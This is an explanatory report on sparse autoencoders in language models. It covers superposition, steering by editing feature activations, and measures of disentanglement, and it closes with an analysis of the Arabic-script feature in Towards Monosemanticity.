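# Sparse autoencoders, disentangled representations and targeted steering of language models

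## Background: how a sparse autoencoder works and how its features are used to steer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long learned list. These entries are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a bug in code. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal space, so a researcher can strengthen or weaken the feature and see how the output changes. This is one kind of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its internal activity while it runs.

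Papers often describe SAE features as disentangled. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, introduces SAEs this way and cites, among others, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). This description makes it easy to expect that changing one feature will change only one behaviour, but whether it does depends on how the features arise and exactly what an edit does to the model. Papers also tend to use the same name for concepts and features. Here, a concept is a property that a person can name, such as past tense or refusal, and a feature is one learned unit of an SAE, which may or may not match a concept.

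### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation there. Each layer adds something to the vector. *CircuitSteer* (2026), a paper on steering at several layers at once, writes this as

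hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where Fₗ covers the layer's two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately: it maps the vector onto a set of units called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and writes the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. Because attention looks only backwards, an activation reflects the token and the text before it, never the text after. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal", where the model cannot yet tell the two senses apart at the word "bar".

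Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to use as units for explaining a model. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to one concept is called monosemantic. In a small one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We have even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to have their own meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply an invertible transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that read from it, and have an identical model.

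### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

SAEs are based on two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, so an activation is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of concepts a model can store still grows exponentially with n under the stricter requirement that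 a linear readout can recover each one.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks trained to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the concepts were always present, the networks represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Fitting in more concepts than dimensions causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of every overlapping direction. Rare concepts interfere less because they seldom occur together.

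Both hypotheses need qualification. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, on which every concept is a direction, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, which language models arrange around a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and whether a given concept is a direction can depend on how one defines the concept. For example, simple linear readouts of a network trained on the board game Othello distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when researchers relabelled the pieces as "my piece" and "your piece". The survey also reviews work by Park and colleagues, who treat the claim that a linear readout can measure a concept as separate from the claim that adding a vector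 can change it. They prove that the two claims coincide, given a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for a model's last layer, whereas steering for sentiment has worked best in middle layers.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two concepts lie on perpendicular axes and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both concepts, yet the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which one on-off neuron has to serve four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first concept, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training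 therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even when directions are not crowded together. Superposition is still a well-motivated assumption about large models, and SAEs are built on it.

### The autoencoder, step by step

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation x that it takes in. For each feature i the encoder multiplies x by a learned weight vector wᵢ, adds a learned constant and applies a ReLU:

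fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The result is the feature's activation, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds x from the features that are active:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The encoder uses wᵢ to detect the feature and the decoder uses dᵢ to write it, and training may set the two vectors differently. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a good detector need not point in the direction of what it detects, which is why researchers usually take the decoder direction as the feature's representation in the model.

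Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over a large collection of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with feature activation and so drives most features to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without this penalty, a hidden layer this wide could reproduce its input without separating anything. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also multiply each term of the penalty by the length of dᵢ, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activation and lengthening the direction. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature matches a concept or how its direction affects the model's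 output, so it can't guarantee that a feature will do either, and both have to be tested on the trained SAE.

The expansion factor of an SAE is the number of features divided by the dimension of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on an MLP layer of 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 to 256, giving 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of 2024. In all three, L0, the average number of features active on a token, was below 300, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Researchers choose the number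 of features before training, so it does not measure how many concepts the model contains.

The L1 penalty in the ReLU version above also shrinks the features that ought to be active, so their strengths come out too low. Later variants mostly change how they decide which features are active. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the feature list, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself, so that the first features stay general while later ones specialise. Dead features are also partly a training problem.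 Shi and colleagues report that TopK with an extra loss term for dead features held the dead share to 7% in an SAE of 16 million features on GPT-4, whereas the share can reach 90% at large widths without such measures.

### Three directions in a plane

A case small enough to check by hand, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows what the encoder can and cannot recover. Take three unit directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

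d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two directions is −½. Suppose each direction represents one concept and the SAE has learned the directions perfectly, with encoder weights equal to the decoder directions and all constants at zero.

If only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the activation is 2d₁ = (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the features are (2, 0, 0), which match the concepts' actual strengths. The same holds for any one concept at any strength, so two dimensions can represent three concepts without error as long as only one is present at a time.

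If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂, and the dot products are 1 − ½, −½ + 1 and −½ − ½. The ReLU then gives feature values of (0.5, 0.5, 0). The encoder picks the right two features, but each concept cancels half of the other's value, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Different encoder weights would not fix this. To measure the first concept correctly both alone and in pairs, w₁ would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂ and d₃, but the three dot products must sum to zero because the three directions do. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the activation is zero, and no method can distinguish it from an activation with no concepts present.

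In the two-concept case, the information is still there, and a slower procedure that searches for the sparsest combination of directions would return (1, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues tried some of the classic methods for doing this but decided against them, partly because they require too much computation on large datasets and partly because a strong method might extract concepts that the model's own simple layers can't recover. According to Shi and colleagues, for a single linear map to recover every combination of concepts, the layer's width has to grow nearly with the square of the number of concepts present at once, while for sparse search it needs to grow only about in proportion to that number. The sparsity penalty in effect assumes that few concepts are present on any one token. When several related concepts often occur together, even a perfectly trained SAE can get their strengths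 wrong.

### Steering with a feature

To steer with a feature, a researcher interrupts the model at the layer where the SAE was fitted, edits the activation and lets the later layers continue from the edited version. Jørgensen and Hansen set out the standard procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues:

1. Encode x to get all the feature activations, decode them to get x̂, and store the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
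2. Replace the activation of the chosen feature i with a chosen value c.
3. Decode the edited list of features.
4. Add e back, and pass the result x′ to the rest of the model.

The decoder is a plain sum, so everything except the edited term cancels, and the four steps reduce to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

The edit moves the activation along one decoder direction, dᵢ, and leaves every other term of the sum unchanged. It may still affect how strongly later layers detect concepts whose directions overlap with dᵢ.

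This result depends on the error term. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the model receives the edited reconstruction itself, so the activation loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, even on tokens where the edit changes nothing. With an SAE that explains 65% of the variance, about a third of the variance would be lost. Damage to the model's general ability in such an experiment may therefore come mostly from the reconstruction rather than the feature.

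Setting a feature to a chosen value is clamping. Ablation is clamping to zero. A third option skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple α of the decoder direction to every token, x′ = x + αdᵢ. The three differ in how they treat a token on which the feature is already active:

| Edit | Change where the feature is at 3 | Change where the feature is at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | +7dᵢ | +10dᵢ |
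| Ablate | −3dᵢ | none |
| Add 10dᵢ | +10dᵢ | +10dᵢ |

Ablation can remove only what the encoder has detected, so ablating a feature does nothing if the concept is present but the feature is inactive. Addition has the practical advantage that the SAE doesn't have to run once the steering vector has been computed. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) computes this vector by multiplying a coefficient, the feature's largest observed activation and its decoder direction.

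The effect of steering depends on the size of the edit as well as its direction. The 2026 reissue of *Scaling Monosemanticity* measures this size in multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the training data, and its experiments mostly use values between −10 and 10. A negative value subtracts the direction, although the encoder never outputs negative values. Interesting changes in behaviour usually required values outside the range that the feature reaches on real text. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is because a concept normally activates several related features together, while the experiment changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produces nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Other groups set the strength relative to the length of the activation vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports mean lengths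 of about 1,577, 772 and 35 at the steered layers of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model. An added vector of length 400 would be about half as long as a typical activation in that Gemma model and more than eleven times as long as one in the Llama model, so raw coefficients from different papers are not comparable.

### What steering competes with

Researchers compare SAE steering with several older and mostly simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for controlling language models, tests most of them side by side. Prompting means describing the wanted behaviour in words. In AxBench, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction precedes the user's request. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, updating either all its weights or, as in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of added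 ones.

The other two methods also produce a direction, as an SAE does, but they start from labelled examples. A linear probe learns a vector w whose dot product with an activation predicts whether the concept is present. The probe is designed for detection, but one can add w to the activations to test whether it also steers the model. A difference-in-means vector requires no training. It is the average activation over texts that show the concept minus the average over texts that do not, and one steers by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. Wu and colleagues trace the technique to 2016 work on image generators.

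Both methods require someone to name the concept beforehand and collect examples of it, 144 per concept in AxBench. An SAE requires neither during training, and it may offer directions for concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Labels come in after training, when a researcher who wants to steer towards a given concept must find its feature among thousands or millions. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of finding it. One relied on descriptions that a language model had written for each feature, and the other chose the feature whose activations best separated the labelled examples.

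## What "disentangled" means, and the argument from disentanglement to steering

Image researchers were calling representations "disentangled" years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos et al., 2018) traces the idea back at least to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learning codes in which each unit corresponds to one relevant factor of the data. Researchers began using the word for this property much later, and they have never fully agreed on what it means.

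### Factors of variation

*Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), describes data as the product of factors of variation, separate causes that tend to change independently of one another. In a photograph, these include the light sources and the shapes and surface materials of the objects. Each pixel mixes all of these factors, since its brightness depends on the lighting, the surface and any shadow that falls there. A disentangled representation would keep the factors in separate parts. When discussing language models, this report uses *concept* where this older work uses *factor*.

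Disentangling keeps information that invariance, the more familiar goal at the time, would discard. A system that recognises facial expressions could be made invariant to whose face it sees, but it would then lose that information. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses this example to argue for a representation that separates identity from expression and keeps both, so that it can serve either task. Bengio and his co-authors argue that, because nobody knows in advance which factors later tasks will need, the safest course is to separate as many as possible and discard as little as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) says more specifically that a linear transformation should recover each factor, ideally from only a few units, which is a looser requirement than one unit per factor.

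Bengio and colleagues leave open how to train such a representation, but they list some general assumptions about the world that might help. One is sparsity, the assumption that only a small fraction of the possible factors matters for any given observation. SAE training relies on the same assumption.

The best-known attempt to turn the goal into a training objective is the β-VAE of 2017. It is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder maps an image x to a probability distribution q(z|x) over a short vector z and a decoder rebuilds the image from z. Training maximises

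E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed distribution p(z) whose coordinates are independent. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. A larger β favours independent coordinates more strongly but makes the reconstruction somewhat worse. Researchers judge the result with a precursor of feature steering, in which they vary one coordinate, hold the others fixed and look at how the decoded image changes. If only the colour changes, they call it the colour coordinate.

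### A formal definition

By 2018 researchers disagreed on what counted as disentangled, particularly on whether each factor should occupy a single dimension. β-VAE and most of the measures in use assumed that it should, while other work allowed a factor to occupy several. Higgins and her co-authors proposed a definition in terms of changes to the world. Their example is a grid on which one object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour around a circular scale of hues. An object that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, so every change is reversible. These changes form a mathematical group, G, which splits into three independent parts, one for each kind of change.

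Let f map each state of the world w to its representation. The definition has two conditions. First, changing the world and then representing it must give the same result as representing it and then making a corresponding change in the representation:

f(g · w) = g · f(w) for every change g in G

Second, the representation must split into subspaces so that each part of G acts only on its own subspace. For the grid world, one can write down such a representation by hand, with horizontal position, vertical position and hue on three separate circles, so that each kind of change rotates one circle. A model in the β-VAE family, from *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), satisfied the definition approximately when trained on images of the grid, but it lost the circular structure.

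Each circle takes up two dimensions, so this representation is disentangled even though no single unit carries hue. The same would hold for the days of the week, which language models also arrange in a circle. The definition also depends on how one chooses to split the changes. A representation that puts both kinds of movement in one subspace is disentangled if position counts as a single factor, but not if the two movements count separately. Some splits are impossible. By this definition, no representation can disentangle three-dimensional rotation into three axes, because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing so in the reverse order.

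### What changes with a finished language model

In a β-VAE, the decoder trained to reconstruct images also produces the image when someone varies a coordinate. An SAE's decoder outputs only an activation, which the later layers of the language model turn into text. Researchers train the SAE with the language model frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, so SAE training has no influence on what those layers do with an edit.

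Having more features than dimensions also means that the decoder directions can't all be independent, so steering with one feature can change the values of others. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the activation 2d₁ has feature values (2, 0, 0). Steering with the second feature by adding 2d₂ gives an activation that encodes to (1, 1, 0), so the edit to the second feature has halved the first. The later layers receive only the activation, without the list of features, so this edit has the same effect on them as a text that produced the same activation.

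The image datasets also came with a list of the factors used to generate the images, but language has no agreed list of concepts. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, illustrate the difficulty with an electrical circuit. One can measure its temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four quantities vary freely. Representations with and without a unit for voltage are both correct, and which is better depends on the task.

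If a true list of factors exists, a training method may still fail to find it. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) call a method identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the true factors up to harmless differences such as their order and scale. Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee without further assumptions. A 2018 theorem shows that no unsupervised method can guarantee disentanglement unless the model or the data supplies some bias.

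### Measuring disentanglement

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed set of measures, extending one that Eastwood and Williams published in 2018. Suppose a dataset has labels for K concepts and the representation has m features. For each concept j, one trains a probe to predict the label from all the features. Rᵢⱼ is the share that feature i contributes to the prediction, and the shares for each concept add up to 1.

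Disentanglement asks how many concepts each feature serves. One first rescales feature i's shares so that they add up to 1 across concepts, which gives Pᵢⱼ, and then computes

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

The sum is a negative entropy. Dᵢ is 1 if the feature helps predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all K. The overall score D averages the Dᵢ, weighting each feature by its total contribution, so unused features don't affect it.

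Completeness asks the converse question, how many features each concept needs:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ logₘ Rᵢⱼ

Cⱼ is 1 if only one feature contributes and 0 if all m features contribute equally. The overall score C is the unweighted average of Cⱼ over concepts.

Informativeness, Iⱼ, is 1 minus the prediction error of the probe, so it shows whether the concept is recoverable at all. Explicitness asks how simple a probe can be and still recover it. One trains probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plots their error. If Aⱼ is the area between this curve and the lowest error reached, then

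Eⱼ = 1 − Aⱼ / (½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best))

where ℓ_base is the error of a trivial guess and ℓ_best the lowest error possible. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. The S in DCI-ES is size, K/m.

A representation can score perfectly on informativeness and explicitness but 0 on disentanglement. This happens when every unit is an equal mixture of all the concepts and a linear map can undo the mixing. Adding units also raises informativeness and explicitness without separating the concepts any better. On images with seven known factors, Eastwood and colleagues found that informativeness rose from 0.75 for an autoencoder with 5 units to 1.0 for one with 500, and explicitness from 0.74 to 0.93. High scores on both are therefore unsurprising in an SAE with thousands of features.

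Now suppose that an SAE has 1,000 features and that one concept is spread evenly over 10 of them, none of which serves any other concept. Each of the 10 has Dᵢ = 1. The concept's shares are 1/10 for each of the 10 features and 0 for the rest, so its completeness is

C = 1 − log 10 / log 1000 = 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67

Disentanglement is perfect even though no single feature stands for the concept. The completeness score of 0.67 also depends on the width of the SAE. With a million features and the same 10 in use, completeness would be 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, but controlling the concept would still involve 10 features.

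Disentanglement similarly depends on the list of concepts, and a short list can make a polysemantic feature look perfectly disentangled. If the list has 100 concepts and a feature serves four of them equally, Dᵢ is 1 − log 4 / log 100, or about 0.70. If the list contains only one of those four, Dᵢ is 1.

The other common measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) defines as the average absolute correlation between matched coordinates of the true and the learned variables:

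MCC = (1/K) Σⱼ |corr(f_π(j), zⱼ)|

Here zⱼ is the label of concept j, and π(j) is the feature matched to that concept. Usually π matches each concept to a different feature so as to maximize the total. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, instead choose the best feature for each concept separately, so the same feature can be matched to more than one concept.

MCC counts only one feature per concept, so it penalizes a split concept much more than completeness does. Suppose the concept in the example above is present in half of all texts and each of its 10 features fires on a different tenth of those texts. The sum of the 10 features then recovers the concept exactly, but each feature alone has a correlation of only 0.23 with it.

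MCC can also be too high. Joshi, Saulus and their co-authors tested the common measures on artificial encoders whose behaviour they had fixed in advance. When the true factors were strongly correlated, MCC approached 1 even for an encoder that mixed them all. An encoder that outputs pure noise also gets a positive score, because some of its features match the factors by chance. With m features and n labelled samples, this score grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n). For 16,384 uninformative features, it is about 0.44 with 100 labelled texts and 0.14 with 1,000. The disentanglement score, D, has a related weakness. For an encoder that mixed its factors linearly, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with 10. SAEs usually have hundreds or thousands of features for every labelled concept, so a high D is weak evidence of disentanglement unless a deliberately mixed code of the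 same width scores low on the same test.

### From sparse to selective

Papers on SAEs use several terms, such as "sparse", "interpretable" and "monosemantic", almost interchangeably, although a representation can have one of these properties without another. Random encoder weights followed by a rule that keeps only the 50 largest values would give a sparse code, but there is no reason to expect a person to recognise what its features respond to. A feature is interpretable if someone can say what activates it. The polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues found is interpretable in this sense, because a list of four kinds of text describes it well, but it isn't monosemantic.

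Monosemanticity is a property of a single feature, while disentanglement is a property of the whole representation, so an SAE could have one clean feature for Arabic script among thousands of mixed ones. Even a monosemantic feature can carry information about two factors if they are correlated in the data. If all the Arabic text in a dataset comes from news reports, for example, a feature that responds only to the script also carries information about the genre, and a probe may well use it to predict both.

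A disentangled representation can lack the last property, selectivity, which concerns what happens when someone changes a feature. Let two concepts have the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the encoder use the weights w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25). Each weight vector has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0 with the other, so the features match the strengths of the two concepts exactly. If the concepts are independent in the data, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1. But suppose a later layer measures the second concept as the activation's dot product with d₂. Adding 5d₁ to the activation raises that measurement by 3, and the model behaves as if the second concept were strongly present. The first concept would also affect the measurement slightly on ordinary text, and steering magnifies this error.

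DCI-ES and MCC can't detect this, because they use only unedited activations. Some definitions of disentanglement do cover the effects of changing units. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) splits disentanglement into consistency and restrictiveness. For a unit that is supposed to control the size of an object in an image, consistency means that the size stays the same when the unit is held fixed, even if other units change. Restrictiveness means that changing only this unit changes only the size. Selectivity in steering is close to restrictiveness.

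In *RAVEL*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to language models. They run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the value of a feature with the value it takes on "Tokyo is a large city". If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. They then make the same replacement on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. The Cause score is the share of answers that change correctly, the Iso score is the share that correctly stay the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two. A feature with no effect would get 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, so a Disentangle score of 0.5 may mean very little. The replacement values also come from real text, so a good score doesn't show that the feature stays selective at the much larger values common in steering.

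### The argument

Papers rarely spell out how disentangled features are supposed to lead to precise control. Mueller and colleagues describe it as an implicit assumption: if researchers can find features that represent distinct concepts, they should be able to steer those concepts by changing the features. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Each feature is monosemantic.
2. Features and concepts match one to one.
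3. The features are the model's own variables, meaning quantities that its later layers actually compute with.
4. Changing a feature changes its concept in the model's behaviour and nothing else.

Therefore, a researcher can change one chosen behaviour, and leave the rest alone, by editing the feature for it.

The first premise is still common in introductions to the subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes SAEs as projecting activations into a space where features are "approximately monosemantic". But the conclusion follows from premise 4 without the other premises, as long as one can find the feature for the concept in question. Before anyone has tested premise 4, premises 1 to 3 are reasons to expect it to be true.

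These reasons are not conclusive. In the example with two directions, premises 1 and 2 hold but premise 4 fails. Even with premise 3 added, premise 4 doesn't fully follow, because changing a variable that the model actually uses should also change everything the model computes from it. Huang et al. point out that a city's country determines its continent. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, the model should also place it in Asia. "Nothing else" in premise 4 therefore has to mean nothing except what follows from the concept, and researchers need to decide what follows before they run the test.

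The conclusion needs much less than premise 1 states. Only the edited features need to be monosemantic, and even for those, the effect of the decoder direction matters more than what activates the encoder. A feature might fire on two concepts while its decoder direction promotes only one. Adding that direction would still steer the model cleanly, because this skips the encoder.

Premise 2 combines two claims. The first, that no feature serves two concepts, repeats premise 1. The second, that no concept needs two features, is completeness. The conclusion doesn't require completeness as long as researchers can find all of a concept's features and edit them together. When a concept is split across ten features, as in the case above, one feature may be enough to make a model express the concept, but removing the concept by ablation requires all ten because each covers only a tenth of the texts.

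Premise 3 isn't strictly necessary either, because a difference-in-means vector can steer a model whether or not the model uses that exact direction as a variable. Premise 3 would add a reason to expect an effect seen in one set of tests to appear on other texts. Mueller and co-authors make a similar point when they describe independence and disentanglement as an upper limit on how far one can trust steering in new contexts. Without premise 3, wider testing is needed to justify that trust.

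Premise 4 is a matter of degree. Editing a feature may change its own concept a lot and others slightly, and the proportions may depend on the strength of the edit. Someone adjusting a chatbot's tone can tolerate side effects that would be unacceptable to someone trying to remove a dangerous ability and keep everything else. For many purposes, it would be enough that editing a feature has fewer side effects than using a prompt or a probe direction that changes the target concept equally. Testing either premise 4 or this comparative claim requires editing the feature and measuring other concepts as well as the target.

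## What Towards Monosemanticity showed

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., October 2023) demonstrated in detail that an SAE can extract recognisable features from a language model. The claim that Bricken and colleagues describe as their most important is that these features are "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". This is weaker than premise 1 of the argument above, because it compares features with neurons without establishing how monosemantic any feature is. The paper also includes a few small steering experiments, which are relevant to premise 4.

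### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues trained a language model with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They then trained several SAEs, each on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, and ran nearly all their detailed tests on the one with 4,096 features. They also trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting weights, to see whether an SAE would find the same features in it.

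They chose such a small model partly because it probably contains fewer concepts and partly because a feature's effect on its output is easy to calculate. After the MLP come only a normalisation step and a final matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction through these steps gives a fixed list of numbers vᵢ, the feature's logit weights, with one number per token. Clamping feature i to a value c therefore changes the logits by approximately

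(c − fᵢ(x)) vᵢ

The formula is approximate because the normalisation depends on the whole activation. In a deeper model, later layers would process the edit nonlinearly, so no fixed list of logit weights would describe its full effect. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this near-linear path may make their results "less likely to generalize to multilayer models".

Detecting a kind of text and producing it are also more closely linked in this model than they need be in general. A feature can affect the model's output only by making some next tokens more likely and others less likely, and text of one kind usually continues with more of the same kind. The feature that detects base64, an encoding of binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, therefore also makes the model more likely to produce base64.

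### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues closely studied features for four kinds of text that a simple program can recognise: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. They say they "cherry-picked" these features to make the analysis easier. A feature for text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to check automatically.

Their detector for Arabic script uses the ranges of character codes that the Unicode standard reserves for it. For a string s, it estimates

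log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

which is positive when the string is likelier in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic script accounts for only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, an increase of more than 600 times. The share depends heavily on the strength of the activation. It is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Ablating the feature therefore also affects the 19% of active tokens that are not in Arabic script, but usually only slightly.

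The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature was active on all five. Many Arabic characters span two tokens, and the feature typically responds only to the second, while another feature covers the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the detector was 0.74. So even in the paper's main example, features and concepts don't match one-to-one. Base64 also has three features in this SAE, compared with one in the smallest SAE.

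The SAE learned only from the neurons' activations, so the feature's effect on the model's output is separate evidence about what the feature does. Most of its logit weights are near zero, and the small group of high weights belongs mainly to Arabic characters and the tokens that begin them. When the researchers ablated the feature on real text, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The only predictions that improved were for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is good evidence that the model's predictions on ordinary Arabic text depend on the direction the SAE found.

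In the steering test, Bricken and colleagues prompted the model with the numbers 1 to 10, separated by commas, which have an obvious continuation. They clamped the feature to its highest observed value and report that the model then generated Arabic text. This value is within the feature's natural range, whereas many later steering experiments use values well beyond it.

This test shows that the feature can control the script, but it provides little evidence about selectivity. Switching to Arabic replaces the whole continuation, leaving almost nothing for a selective edit to preserve. The researchers also didn't measure fluency or any other concept. Bricken and colleagues describe features that promote tokens which then activate the same feature again, so the model might have continued in Arabic partly because it had already written some.

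Towards Monosemanticity checked whether the SAE had just copied a neuron by examining the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had Arabic script in any of its 20 texts, and only in one of them. The Arabic feature's direction is spread over many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone studying only individual neurons would probably have missed the Arabic direction.

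The SAE trained on the second language model has a very similar feature, whose activation has a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. The other three features have close counterparts too:

| Feature | Correlation with its detector | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

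Some of the low correlations in the middle column are caused by the detectors. The base64 detector also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE has a separate feature, and the DNA detector rejects sequences that contain spaces. The average over the four concepts is 0.62, which is roughly an MCC for them, but four concepts chosen for convenience can't represent the thousands of other features.

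The Arabic features in the two models are much less similar in their effects than in when they are active. The correlation between their logit weights is only 0.23. Arabic tokens have high weights in both models, but the small weights on the rest of the vocabulary look like unrelated noise, which Bricken and colleagues attribute to interference from superposition. By the formula above, clamping the feature to a higher value increases these unwanted effects in the same proportion as the intended one.

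### The other features

The researchers used global tests to check whether the typical feature is as easy to interpret as the chosen ones. Before running them, they left out 168 dead features and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Together these make up about 11% of the 4,096 features.

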